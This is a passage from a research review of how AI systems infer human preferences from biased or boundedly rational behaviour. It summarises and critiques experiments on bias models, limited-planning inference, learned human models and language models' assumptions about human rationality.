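Chan and colleagues ran the most systematic test of bias models. They created 20 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions. Three of the states carried rewards, and each reward could take four values, so there were 64 candidate reward functions. The simulated people were either rational or irrational in one of eight ways: Boltzmann noise, the five biases in the table above, and two kinds of short-sightedness. Each person took 3, 15 or 30 steps, and an exact Bayesian calculation gave the posterior over the 64 candidates.

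The score was log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the posterior probability of the true reward function. Ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior gives each candidate a probability of 1/64, for a log loss of 4.16.

When the algorithm assumed Boltzmann noise but the person had some other bias, its log loss could be higher than the prior's, so it would have done better without observing the person at all. This can happen because log loss penalizes confident mistakes. If the wrong model lowers the probability of the true reward function from 1 in 64 to 1 in 1,000, log loss rises from 4.16 to 6.9. The choice of human model mattered far more than the person's actual bias.

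The mistake is easier to see in a second environment, a 5-by-5 grid of slippery ice with two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4, and holes that carry a penalty of 10. A person who looks no more than four steps ahead walks to the nearer reward because they can't see the farther one. The Boltzmann model assumes that they saw both, so the algorithm infers that the nearer reward is worth nearly as much as the farther one, or more.

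The comparison is somewhat unfair to the noise model because Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, which makes the algorithm very confident. Ghosal and colleagues' simulations suggest that fitting β would have closed much of the gap for short-sighted people, though not for optimists. The result shows that a confident noise model can be worse than nothing, but a less confident one might not be.

### Why a biased person can reveal more

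A biased person can be easier to learn from than a rational one if the algorithm models the bias correctly. In the random worlds, every departure from rationality except loss aversion led to better inference than rational behavior did, for at least one strength of the departure. The advantage grew with more data. At 30 steps, inference was best for optimism with ω = 3.16, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10.

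These were the best settings for each bias, and many other settings made inference worse, especially the extreme ones. The label on the second bias is also misleading. Values of n above 1 make people overestimate their control, but at n = 0.1 they treat an action's possible outcomes as almost equally likely and so underestimate their control.

The explanation is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

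information gained = uncertainty about the reward before − uncertainty after seeing the behaviour

Behaviour is informative only if people with different reward functions behave differently. In the icy grid, a rational person makes a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4 whether the other reward is worth 1 or 0, so an observer learns nothing about the other reward from their path. Someone who plans five steps ahead goes for the other reward when it is worth 1 and ignores it when it is worth 0, so an observer can infer its value.

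The same thing happened with the simulated driver merging into traffic. The four candidate reward functions differed only in how much they rewarded keeping up speed. With four candidates, the prior's log loss was ln 4, or 1.386.

| Planning horizon | Log loss | Information gained | Typical probability given to the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 steps | 0.690 | 0.696 | 50% |
| 5 steps | 0.824 | 0.562 | 44% |
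| 7 steps | 1.383 | 0.004 | 25% |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so watching them was almost useless for inferring their preferences. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake the car in front if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise.

Behaviour that splits four equally likely rewards into two pairs provides ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats of information, and behaviour that separates one reward from the other three provides 0.562. These values almost exactly match the gains at horizons of 3 and 5. So the algorithm seems to have learned only whether the driver cared about speed enough to leave the road, which is useful but much less informative than a detailed reward function.

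Chan and colleagues also prove that the advantage has no upper limit. Suppose one action is worth a positive whole number and the other is worth 0. A rational person always takes the first action, so an observer learns nothing about the number. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 makes the wrong choice 27% of the time if the number is 1, 12% if it is 2, and 5% if it is 3, so an observer can infer the number from their error rate.

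This proof assumes that the algorithm has unlimited observations and knows the true β. To tell 9 from 10, the algorithm would have to distinguish an error rate of 1 in 8,100 from 1 in 22,000. If β is unknown, the algorithm can infer only β times the number from the error rate, so the example no longer works.

### Getting the bias roughly right

Nobody will know the exact strength of a real person's bias, so Chan and colleagues also gave the algorithm the right type of bias with the wrong strength. In many cases it still beat the Boltzmann model, which assumes random noise. It also beat that model when the type of bias was slightly wrong. Some simulated people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps while the algorithm assumed that they discounted the future steeply, and others had the reverse mismatch. The algorithm presumably did better in both cases because it still represented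 the person as short-sighted.

This is the most useful of the three findings for anyone building a real system. It supports the modest claim that a rough bias model can do less damage than a confident noise model. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that learning more from a biased person than from a rational one still takes a precise model. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their behaviour reveals more. The study had no real demonstrators, so it is an open question whether people could do this consistently enough.

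### What the simulations leave out

Chan and colleagues' experiments used only simulated people, and in the main comparison the algorithm received the true type and strength of the bias. In part of the driving test, the method that searched for a single best reward function also started from the true one. Its near-perfect similarity score of 0.999 at a horizon of 3 therefore shows that the search stayed near the right answer, but it might not have found that answer from a different starting point.

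There is evidence that people make systematic errors of the kind these models describe. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked 50 people online which of two cup towers they would build with a robot. The stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while the unstable one earned 105 points but fell 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Most people chose the stable tower. A Boltzmann model that uses average points can't predict this for any β, because it never gives the option with the lower average more than half of the choices. A model based on prospect theory, in which people distort both rewards and probabilities, fitted the choices much better. Ten people who built towers with a real robot arm also finished faster when the robot used this model to predict which cups they would take.

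That is a real advantage over the noise model, but only in prediction. Kwon and colleagues gave both models the value of each tower rather than trying to infer it. In the online study, they also scored the models on the same choices they had fitted them to, and the prospect-theory model had five more parameters, so it could hardly fail to match the share of people who chose each tower.

Nobody can give the algorithm a list of a real person's biases, either. One way around this is to detect possible bias without modelling its effect. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) use a language model to flag choices that look biased, and lower β for those choices. Their tests, too, used simulated biased choices.

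Skalse and Abate proved that even the right model often can't identify a hyperbolic discounter's reward function. This is compatible with Chan and colleagues' finding that such a person can be *more* informative than a rational one, because the two results consider different sets of possible reward functions. Chan and colleagues' algorithm chose from 64 reward functions, with rewards in three known places. The theorem allows any reward function, including ones built to produce exactly the same behaviour, and a short list rules out most of these before the inference begins.

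The ambiguity matters when a system uses the inferred reward function to plan with different discounting from the person's, which is the purpose of correcting for the bias. A system that discounted and planned as the person did would avoid the problem, at least in the environment where it had watched them. But if the person was naive, the system would repeat their mistakes, such as buying a gym membership and then not using it.

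## The case for modelling limited planning and attention

A bias-aware model needs a separate equation for each error, and researchers can only write equations for errors they already know about. But many errors may arise from the same cause, because people can't think through every option before they act. Someone who searches only a few steps ahead will miss distant rewards, walk into dead ends, and double back when they notice a better route. A model of limited search produces these errors without a separate equation for each.

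*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) connects this idea to resource-rational analysis, a programme in cognitive science that treats people's decisions as the best they can make with limited mental resources.

A model of limited planning also predicts when people will make mistakes. In the Boltzmann model, the chance of a mistake depends only on how much worse the chosen option is. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, point out that this ignores how hard the better option was to find. In their example, someone prefers an orange star to a blue one and goes to it when both are easy to reach. When the path to the orange star is harder to find, the same person goes to the blue one, even though the best path to the orange star is no longer than before.

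For example, suppose the blue star is worth 4, the orange star is worth 6, and β = 1. In an open room, the person picks orange 88% of the time. In a maze with more forks than they can search, they never find the way to the orange star, so they choose as if it were worth 0 and pick blue 98% of the time. A researcher who knows that blue is worth 4 and fits the Boltzmann model to equal numbers of trips in each place will infer that orange is worth about 3.8. Any positive β would still make blue the better star, because the person picked blue more often overall. With the right search limit in the model, the researcher would disregard the maze trips and infer 6 from the open room.

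### Running a limited planner in reverse

A planner turns a goal into actions. To infer a person's goal, an algorithm can guess many goals, simulate a limited planner pursuing each one, and keep the guesses whose simulated steps match the person's. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduces such an algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS).

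Their simulated person thinks in bursts. In each burst, the person examines a random number of possible future states, then heads for a promising one. They think again only when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. With the paper's usual settings, a burst covers 38 states on average, but the most common length is about half that. The search itself is also noisy:

P(examine state s next) ∝ exp(−[cost so far + estimated cost to the goal] / γ)

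This is the Boltzmann formula again, but the noise affects what the person thinks about instead of what they do. With γ = 0.1, a state that looks one step worse than another is about 22,000 times less likely to be examined next. At that setting, most mistakes come from stopping too early or from a misleading estimate of the distance left.

SIPS runs this planner in reverse as follows:

1. Propose a set of hypotheses, each with a possible goal.
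2. Simulate a limited search for each hypothesis to get a partial plan. Extend the plan only when the person reaches the end of it.
3. After each observed step, multiply each hypothesis's weight by the probability of that observation if the hypothesis were true.
4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, drop the weak ones and copy the strong ones. The algorithm can also propose a new goal close to where the person is now, or a new plan from the point where the old one went wrong.

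The probability of a goal is its share of the total weight. Suppose there are ten hypotheses for each of three gems, and the person picks up a key. If eight of the simulated blue-gem seekers, two of the yellow-gem seekers and none of the red-gem seekers pick up that key, blue has a probability of 80% and yellow 20%.

One test world is a maze of locked doors in which each key works only once. In one example, a person who wants the blue gem uses their first key on the nearest door and gets stuck, because they needed to collect two other keys first. SIPS still infers that they wanted the blue gem, which methods that assume every goal is achievable can't do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this kind of inference essential for AI systems that serve people's values, because people often fail to get what they want.

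### How accurate the inferred goals were

In a pilot study, eight people watched ten walks through the maze, six of them inefficient or unsuccessful, and judged the walker's goal every six steps. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL, which assumed Boltzmann noise. In one walk, the walker turned back to fetch a second key. The human judges and SIPS switched to the blue gem, but Bayesian IRL still favoured the yellow one, because under Boltzmann noise a walker is fairly likely to undo a move for no reason.

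An algorithm can agree with human judges and still be wrong, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested the algorithms on simulated people with known goals. The table gives the share of cases in which each algorithm ranked the true goal highest after seeing three quarters of the person's actions.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL with advance access to the paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
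| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

Ordinary Bayesian IRL did no better than chance on the gem and server tasks. This is little evidence against its human model, because its calculations never converged in worlds that large. The version in the last column used the observed paths to decide which states to calculate, and it beat SIPS on every task. A real system couldn't do this while the person was still acting, so SIPS has a large practical advantage, but it is mostly computational.

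SIPS did better early on. A quarter of the way through, it ranked the right gem highest in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for the version with advance access. It also assigned the true goal a higher probability on three of the four tasks. But the baseline was handicapped here, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fixed its noise parameter, β, at 1. If a goal is worth 1 and the person discounts by 10% a step, this setting implies that someone five steps from the goal will step towards it instead of away from it only 53% of the time. Under this assumption, each step provides very little evidence about the person's goal. Fitting β might have narrowed the gap.

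SIPS also had an advantage because its own planner had generated the inefficient paths. On 150 paths from five real people, it ranked the true goal highest 79% of the time for gems and 73% for block words. That is well above chance, but the test didn't include Bayesian IRL, so it doesn't show that modelling limited planning was the reason.

Picking one goal from a list of 3 to 20 is also much easier than inferring a reward function. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) removes the list by proposing goals based on what the person has done so far. If someone stacks the letter "i" on the letter "n", for example, the algorithm proposes that they are spelling "pink". *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) uses a similar method to teach a robot arm household tasks. A vision-language model proposes short programs that describe the demonstrator's intent,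 and a planner scores how rational the demonstration would have been under each. This raised the success rate by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three. The baselines had no planner-based scoring, so the gain supports inverse planning in general more than any particular limit on planning.

### Inferring how long a person thinks

SIPS uses the same distribution of search lengths for everyone. Jacob and colleagues instead infer each person's computation budget along with their rewards:

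P(action) = Σ over budgets of P(budget) × P(action | reward, budget)

The algorithm has to simulate the person at every possible budget. It can do this with no more computation than the largest budget requires, by using a search method that can stop at any time and give its best answer so far. A search 20 steps deep produces the answers for all the shallower searches on the way.

Jacob and colleagues tested their model in a maze with five exits, on simulated people who searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. It predicted 44% of actions in new situations, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps. It also recovered the search budgets almost perfectly, and they conclude that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from errors in the inferred rewards. They didn't report how large those reward errors were, although the rewards are what matter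 for preference inference.

The gains nearly disappeared with real people. In a game where a speaker describes one of three colours to a listener, the budget was the number of steps of reasoning about what the other player would think. The model identified the colour 84.0% of the time when players were grouped by skill, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version, and 82.7% of the time when rounds were grouped by difficulty, against 83.5%. In chess, it correctly predicted 44.17% of moves, compared with 43.77% for a model that instead adjusted how players explore moves and 42.06% for imitation without search.

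The chess budgets seem to measure something real, since they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating, and the time allowed per move. But the study assumed that every player wanted to win, so it couldn't test whether knowing someone's budget helps to infer what they want.

### What people leave out

People can also go wrong by ignoring part of the situation. In the model that Banerjee and colleagues use, a driver plans perfectly, but with a simplified picture that contains only some of the objects on the road. Each picture has a value:

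value of a picture = how well its plan would work in the real world − number of objects in it

A driver overtaking on a motorway should include the car in the passing lane in their mental picture of the road and leave out the one parked on the verge. Banerjee and colleagues add biases, such as a tendency to overlook ice, to the value of each possible picture. In their model, the driver then chooses a picture with a probability given by the Boltzmann formula.

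They simulated 1,000 drivers in a small grid world, each with a random combination of biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars. From 125 drives per person, the algorithm recovered the ice and cone biases well but the parked-car bias poorly. A driver loses 10 points for hitting a cone, so a bias worth up to 50 points can easily decide whether the driver notices it. Hitting a parked car loses the driver 100 points and also forfeits the 100 for reaching the goal, so almost everyone notices parked cars that are in the way, whatever their bias, and their driving reveals little about that bias.

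Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether standard IRL could explain a driver who overlooked ice. They gave it the true reward function and let it fit the noise, the discount rate and added bonuses for driving on ice. The best fit still drove more erratically than the original driver, sometimes missed the goal, and mostly used only one of two ice patches that the original driver had used about equally. Those particular bonuses were therefore not enough. A reward function with a separate value for each action in each square could match how often the driver took each action, but it would treat ice as something the driver wanted.

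The method also worked in a realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Using about 12 minutes of driving from each of 215 simulated drivers, it reliably recovered three biases in which vehicles they watched. In both experiments, the method was given the rewards and inferred only the biases. A system could first learn a person's biases from tasks with known goals, as Reddy and colleagues did, and then infer their preferences. However, the study did not test the method on real drivers.

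### Ten steps ahead on Google Maps

The largest test of limited planning on human behaviour comes from route-finding. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) inferred a reward for each stretch of road from 110 million trips. Maximum-entropy IRL accounts for every possible route to the destination, which is very slow on a map with 200 million states. The paper's method accounts for every route only over the next *H* steps and assumes that the traveller takes the single best path after that.

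A horizon of ten steps gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than the full calculation, although the researchers had expected a trade-off between speed and accuracy. They suggest that people may plan the same way, weighing nearby options in detail and approximating the rest.

That is plausible, but the gain in accuracy over the next-best IRL method was tiny, at 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. The paper's significance threshold was p < 0.122, much looser than the usual 0.05. The headline gains of 15.9% and 24.1% are over a hand-tuned system that did not use IRL. A more detailed reward function improved accuracy far more than changing the horizon did. In the nine-city test on cars, replacing a simple linear reward with the most flexible one raised the share of routes matched exactly from 45.5% to 50.3%, while replacing the full calculation with the ten-step horizon raised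 it from 50.1% to 50.3%.

The trips also came from people whose navigation app was suggesting routes to them, so some of the planning in the data may be the app's rather than their own.

A reward can predict routes without describing a preference. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the algorithm gave the gated stretch a large positive reward. This improved the prediction by making up for the map error, but it did not mean that drivers liked the gated stretch. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect what travellers want.

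### Foresight that changes from moment to moment

Planning ten steps ahead may be too much when a car is about to hit you and too little on an empty road. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2026) lets the planning depth vary with the situation. It is also the only paper here that checks whether a better model of people's planning changes the rewards inferred from real behaviour.

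Kim and colleagues used two games. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a series of simulated roads. In the other, taken from an earlier study, 47 people overtook cars on a three-lane motorway. The standard method, adversarial IRL, trains a network to tell a person's moves from a simulated player's, and uses that network's reward to train the player until its moves are hard to distinguish from the person's. Kim and colleagues trained several simulated players for each person, with the same reward function but different planning depths: 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps for pedestrians, and 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for drivers. A separate network then learned how to mix these players in each situation.

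Each simulated player has a learned estimate of the rewards beyond its planning depth, so the depth is not a hard limit on foresight. If that estimate were perfect, every depth would give the same training signal on average. The inferred depth is therefore only a rough proxy for how far ahead somebody looks.

The table shows how often each method's top prediction matched the person's actual move on maps and traffic scenarios not used in training.

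| Method | Pedestrians | Drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Depths mixed, but fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Depth varies with the situation | 0.647 | 0.718 |
| Plain imitation, with no reward function | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Varying the depth clearly beat the standard method. For pedestrians, most of the improvement came from switching to a single fixed depth, while for drivers about half came from letting the depth change with the situation.

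Plain imitation, which learns to copy moves, was more accurate in both games. Drivers pressed nothing on 79.4% of the held-out steps, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would match plain imitation's accuracy and beat every IRL method in the table. But when the models had to play whole games, the varying-depth model's success rate was closer to each person's than plain imitation's was. The average gap was 0.178 against 0.190 for pedestrians and 0.119 against 0.141 for drivers.

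Kim and colleagues also looked for links between the inferred depths and personality. More anxious pedestrians varied their depth less (correlation −0.295, p = 0.033), but this was no longer significant after controlling for their scores in the game. More impulsive drivers planned further ahead near other cars, while more impulsive pedestrians tended to do the opposite. The drivers' depth shifts also varied widely between training runs. These results are weak evidence that the model measures a real trait.

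The inferred rewards changed little, which is the important result for preference inference. For each person, Kim and colleagues calculated the correlation between two inferred reward functions across all actions in many situations. They compared the two methods with each other, and also compared repeated runs of the same method.

| Rewards compared | Pedestrians | Drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varying depth and standard method | 0.75 | 0.86 |
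| Two runs with varying depth | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Two runs of the standard method | 0.85 | 0.83 |

For drivers, switching to the richer human model changed the inferred rewards about as much as rerunning the same method did. For pedestrians, it changed them slightly more. So predictive accuracy rose by nine or ten percentage points with almost no detectable change in the inferred preferences.

One explanation is that the standard method had already inferred the rewards fairly well, but predicted behaviour badly because its model of planning was poor. Some evidence supports this. In all ten types of situation that Kim and colleagues examined, both methods inferred that pedestrians preferred moving forward to waiting, even though pedestrians waited more often in six of them. Both methods had therefore distinguished pedestrians' desire to cross from their decision to wait for a gap.

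The other explanation is that both methods are wrong in the same way. They learned from the same behaviour with similar reward networks, so they could easily share errors. Two reward functions with a correlation of 0.86 can also still disagree about the best action when a car is coming.

The study can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows the players' true reward functions. Kim and colleagues say that they don't treat the inferred reward as the true one. They did test whether they could recover known depths from simulated players. The test worked well for how much pedestrians' depth changed near cars, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But it kept the simulated players' policies fixed and re-estimated only the mix of depths, so it didn't check the rewards.

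A fuller test would run both methods from scratch on simulated pedestrians with varying foresight and a known reward function. For the real players, the game's scoring rule could be used as a partial check on the inferred preferences. Players knew they would earn points for moving forward and finishing early, and lose 100 to 1,000 points if hit, depending on the car's colour. But their real goals may differ from the game's, as with the landing pad in Hong and colleagues' experiment. Some may dislike being run over more than the points penalty reflects.

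## The case for learning the human model from data

Bias-aware and bounded-planning models can correct only for errors that a researcher has thought of, and nobody has a complete list. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. An algorithm that assumes hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A system acting on that inference could delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

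The alternative is to learn the human model from examples with a neural network, which can approximate it without anyone specifying the biases. Some assumption is still necessary, because any behaviour fits any reward function if the human model can be anything. Shah and colleagues looked for weak assumptions that might be enough.

### Learning a planner, then running it in reverse

The human model was a value iteration network, which uses ten rounds of updates to approximate the usual way of solving the Bellman equation. Training sets the weights that control each update. If the demonstrators overestimate the chance that a move will work, training can build the overestimate into the weights.

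The network is differentiable, so gradient descent can adjust either its weights or the reward function, holding the other fixed, until the network behaves like the person.

Adjusting both at once fails without further assumptions, since someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its negative. Shah and colleagues assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and then tried two ways of ruling out the absurd solutions:

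- *Some rewards are known.* The algorithm fits the planner on 7,000 tasks with known rewards, freezes it, and infers the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.
- *People are close to optimal.* The algorithm first trains the network on 7,000 simulated tasks to plan like a perfect agent. From that starting point, it adjusts the planner and the rewards together on 8,000 tasks with unknown rewards.

The tasks were random 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. One simulated demonstrator was optimal and five were biased: a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated one, a myopic planner, an overconfident planner and an underconfident one. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise, making twelve demonstrators. A demonstration was a full policy, giving the demonstrator's choice in every square, which is far more than an observer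 would learn from one path through the grid.

The score was the return from planning perfectly with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the best possible return. In the first two rows below, the same network learned to copy a perfect or a Boltzmann-rational planner instead of the actual demonstrator. The last two columns average the published scores, first for the demonstrators without noise and then for those with noise.

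| Human model | All twelve | Without noise | With noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assumed optimal | 67.0% | 87% | 47% |
| Assumed Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 75% | 85% |
| Learned from known rewards | 89.5% | 87% | 92% |
| Learned jointly, from a near-optimal start | 86.4% | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumed optimal | 71.9% | 96% | 48% |

On average, learning the human model worked better than assuming one. But for the six demonstrators without noise, it did no better than assuming that people are optimal, even though five of the six were biased. Much of the overall gain therefore seems to come from learning whether the person is noisy. Fitting β might have done that more simply, but the experiment didn't include that baseline.

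The best evidence that the network learned a real bias comes from the noisy hyperbolic discounters. Learning from known rewards earned 98.5% for the naive discounter and 98.8% for the sophisticated one, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% under the Boltzmann assumption. For the noisy overconfident demonstrator, learning did worse than the Boltzmann assumption, at 79.2% compared with 84.1%.

These scores also measure return, which can be high even when the inferred values are inaccurate. As Shah and colleagues point out, a system that knows only where the best square is can go there and stay, even if it has the values of the other six squares badly wrong.

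### What the approximation cost

In the last row of the table, an exact planner replaces the network. When the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner earned 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the planner learned from known rewards and 88.5% for joint learning. It also beat both learned planners on every biased demonstrator without noise. For the overconfident demonstrator, it earned 97.5% despite using the wrong human model, compared with 82.1% for the approximate planner trained on 7,000 examples of that demonstrator's overconfidence.

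Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning biases, but this is too pessimistic given their own results. The exact planner's return fell from 98.1% with an optimal demonstrator to 8.7% with a Boltzmann-rational one, and over all twelve demonstrators it did much worse than either learned planner. Real people are noisy, so the results for noisy demonstrators matter at least as much as those for noiseless ones. The table also leaves out the fairest comparison, an exact planner that allows for noise.

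### Good predictions from a useless reward function

Shah and colleagues also measured predictive accuracy. They kept each reward function, moved the walls, and checked how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next move. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

| Method | Moves predicted | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned jointly, no near-optimal start | 72.4% | 2.6% |
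| Learned jointly, near-optimal start | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Learned from known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

The method that predicted moves most accurately recovered an almost worthless reward function, while the least accurate method recovered the best one. The exact planner barely beat chance, which is 20% with five possible moves. Several moves are often equally good, which limits any method's accuracy, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap.

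The method in the top row predicted best for all twelve demonstrators but earned 2.6% for each of them. Without a near-optimal start, nothing forces the network to assign high rewards to what the person wants. The inferred rewards can be arbitrary as long as the reward function and the planner together produce the right moves. The identical returns suggest that these rewards led to much the same behaviour whatever the demonstrator had done.

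A researcher who had compared these methods on real people, with only predictive accuracy to go by, would have picked the worst one.

### Skipping the planner

If the learned planner is the least reliable part of the method, it may be better not to learn one. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without representing how the person plans. Each training task includes recordings of someone's behaviour and a set of situations labelled with their true rewards. One part of the network compresses the recordings into a summary of the task, and another uses that summary to predict the reward of any situation. Training minimises the squared error of these predictions.

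Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, this method approaches the best return achievable from the available behaviour. The proof assumes that the network can represent the right answer, that training finds it, and that the people whose rewards the system infers behave like the people in the training data.

The theorem guarantees the best average result, but the inferred reward function may still be wrong. In the earlier example, option B arrives in three steps, and the alternative, A, is immediate and worth 4. If B is worth 3 to half the people in the training data and 12 to the other half, and the two groups behave identically, the network will predict 7.5, which is wrong for both groups. Acting on that prediction still gives the higher return on average, because when the system picks B, the first group loses 1 and the second gains 8. If nine-tenths of the training data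 came from the first group, the prediction would drop to 3.9 and the system would pick A. The mix of people in the dataset therefore acts as a prior.

With 5,000 training examples, the method came close to the maximum return for every type of demonstrator on Shah and colleagues' grids. It matched or beat the planner learned from known rewards in all twelve cases. So most of the loss that Shah and colleagues attributed to learning a human model came from their particular network, and their 2019 result is no longer a good reason to give up on learning one.

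The method also worked on simulated robot arms. In one test, the demonstrator only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking anything up. Scores measured how close the object was to its goal, from 0 (the starting distance) to 1 (the goal itself). A robot trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true reward and about 0 for methods that imitate the demonstrator.

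In another test, the demonstrator circled the mirror image of the goal, on the wrong side of the table. The inferred reward led to a score of 0.93 on a reaching task, compared with 0.96 for the true reward. Consistent mistakes did less harm than random ones because the network can learn to reverse a consistent mistake. The same explanation applies to Chan and colleagues' finding that biased people can be informative, but here nobody had to write down the bias.

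The main robot experiments used 12.8 million reward labels, 10,000 for each of 1,280 tasks. With 80 tasks and 100 labels each, the score fell to 0.50 for reaching and 0.02 for picking up and placing an object. A variant that predicts the goal's position instead of a reward scored 0.93 and 0.76 respectively from 80 tasks, so knowing what form the goal takes can replace a lot of data. Robots also learned to exploit errors in the inferred reward when the labels hadn't covered situations they reached later.

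The labels and the demonstrators both came from a simulator. A researcher could collect such data from real people by assigning them goals, as Hong and colleagues did with Lunar Lander. This method depends on whether people pursue an assigned goal in the same way as their own, which is an open question.

### Learning one person's rules

A less ambitious approach fixes the general shape of the human model and learns the details for each person. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) did this for people choosing which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, people described using shortcuts, such as caring whether a patient has dependents but not how many.

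The model has two stages. A learned function *h* first edits each fact about a patient, and the edited facts are then added up and compared:

P(choose patient 1) = σ( Σ [h(fact about patient 1) − h(same fact about patient 2)] )

Here σ turns the difference into a probability. If σ is the logistic function, this is the Bradley-Terry model applied to edited facts. Each *h* can be a straight line, a threshold or a curve that levels off, but it can't switch between rising and falling. In some versions, one fact can change how the model edits the others.

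In the model fitted to one participant's choices, whether a patient had any dependents mattered much more than how many, and the years of life gained from a transplant mattered only if the patient had none. The model predicted 78% of this person's choices, while a logistic classifier with a fixed weight for each fact predicted 76%.

Average accuracy across participants was just as close. In a study of 15 people, the two-stage model and the logistic classifier both scored 90%. In a second study of 40 people, the two-stage model scored 90% and the classifier 89%. The paper's Bradley-Terry baseline scored only 78% in the second study, but the two-stage model uses the same Bradley-Terry formula in its final step, so the baseline's lower score isn't evidence against the formula. The learned rules are easier for a person to inspect and correct, but they hardly improve prediction.

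The gain was larger for simulated people who followed known shortcuts, where the two-stage model scored 89% and the logistic classifier 85%. The two-stage model also recovered the correct thresholds for one simulated person, who gave patients one point for having any dependents and another for having waited more than six years.

The rule a person follows may not reflect their preferences. A participant who treats one dependent and three dependents alike may be saving effort, or may believe that the number of dependents is morally irrelevant. The function *h* would be the same in both cases. Cousins and colleagues measured how well the model predicts choices and how readable it is, but had no separate record of what the participants would want on reflection.

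### Language models as ready-made human models

Language models have learned from an enormous amount of text about people, so a developer could ask one what somebody's behaviour implies about their preferences. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on both predicting choices from preferences and inferring preferences from choices.

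In the first test, several language models predicted which of two gambles people would take in 9,831 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with always picking the gamble with the higher expected value. People's choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. The stronger models generally predicted more rational choices than the weaker ones did. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its answers came closer to what humans had chosen.

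In the second test, the language models compared 47 decisions and judged which ones gave the strongest evidence that a person liked a particular candy. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with people's ranking and at 0.95 with a Bayesian calculation based on Luce's choice rule. People reason about each other as if everyone were roughly rational, and GPT-4o did the same.

The 0.97 result is encouraging only if the human onlookers were right about what the choosers liked, and this couldn't be checked because nobody knew the choosers' true preferences. People also don't always assume that others are rational. The judges in Evans and colleagues' study, for example, attributed choices to temptation.

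*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes a cruder mistake. Language models were told that people had chosen 28 units of one invented currency over 26 of another. The larger amount is enough to explain the choice, but GPT-4o concluded every time that people preferred the chosen currency itself.

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2024, and later results are mixed. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models maximise expected gains by default and show only weak loss aversion. In management experiments, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that language models had the same biases as people but were more rational on average. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, and often more rational ones in tasks about beliefs. In strategic games, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025)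 found that models departed from the theoretical solution in the same ways as people, but to a greater degree.

These later experiments mostly had the models make choices themselves or play the part of a participant. These choices are only indirect evidence of what the models assume about people, so the claim that current models overestimate human rationality is plausible but not well established.

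### Centaur

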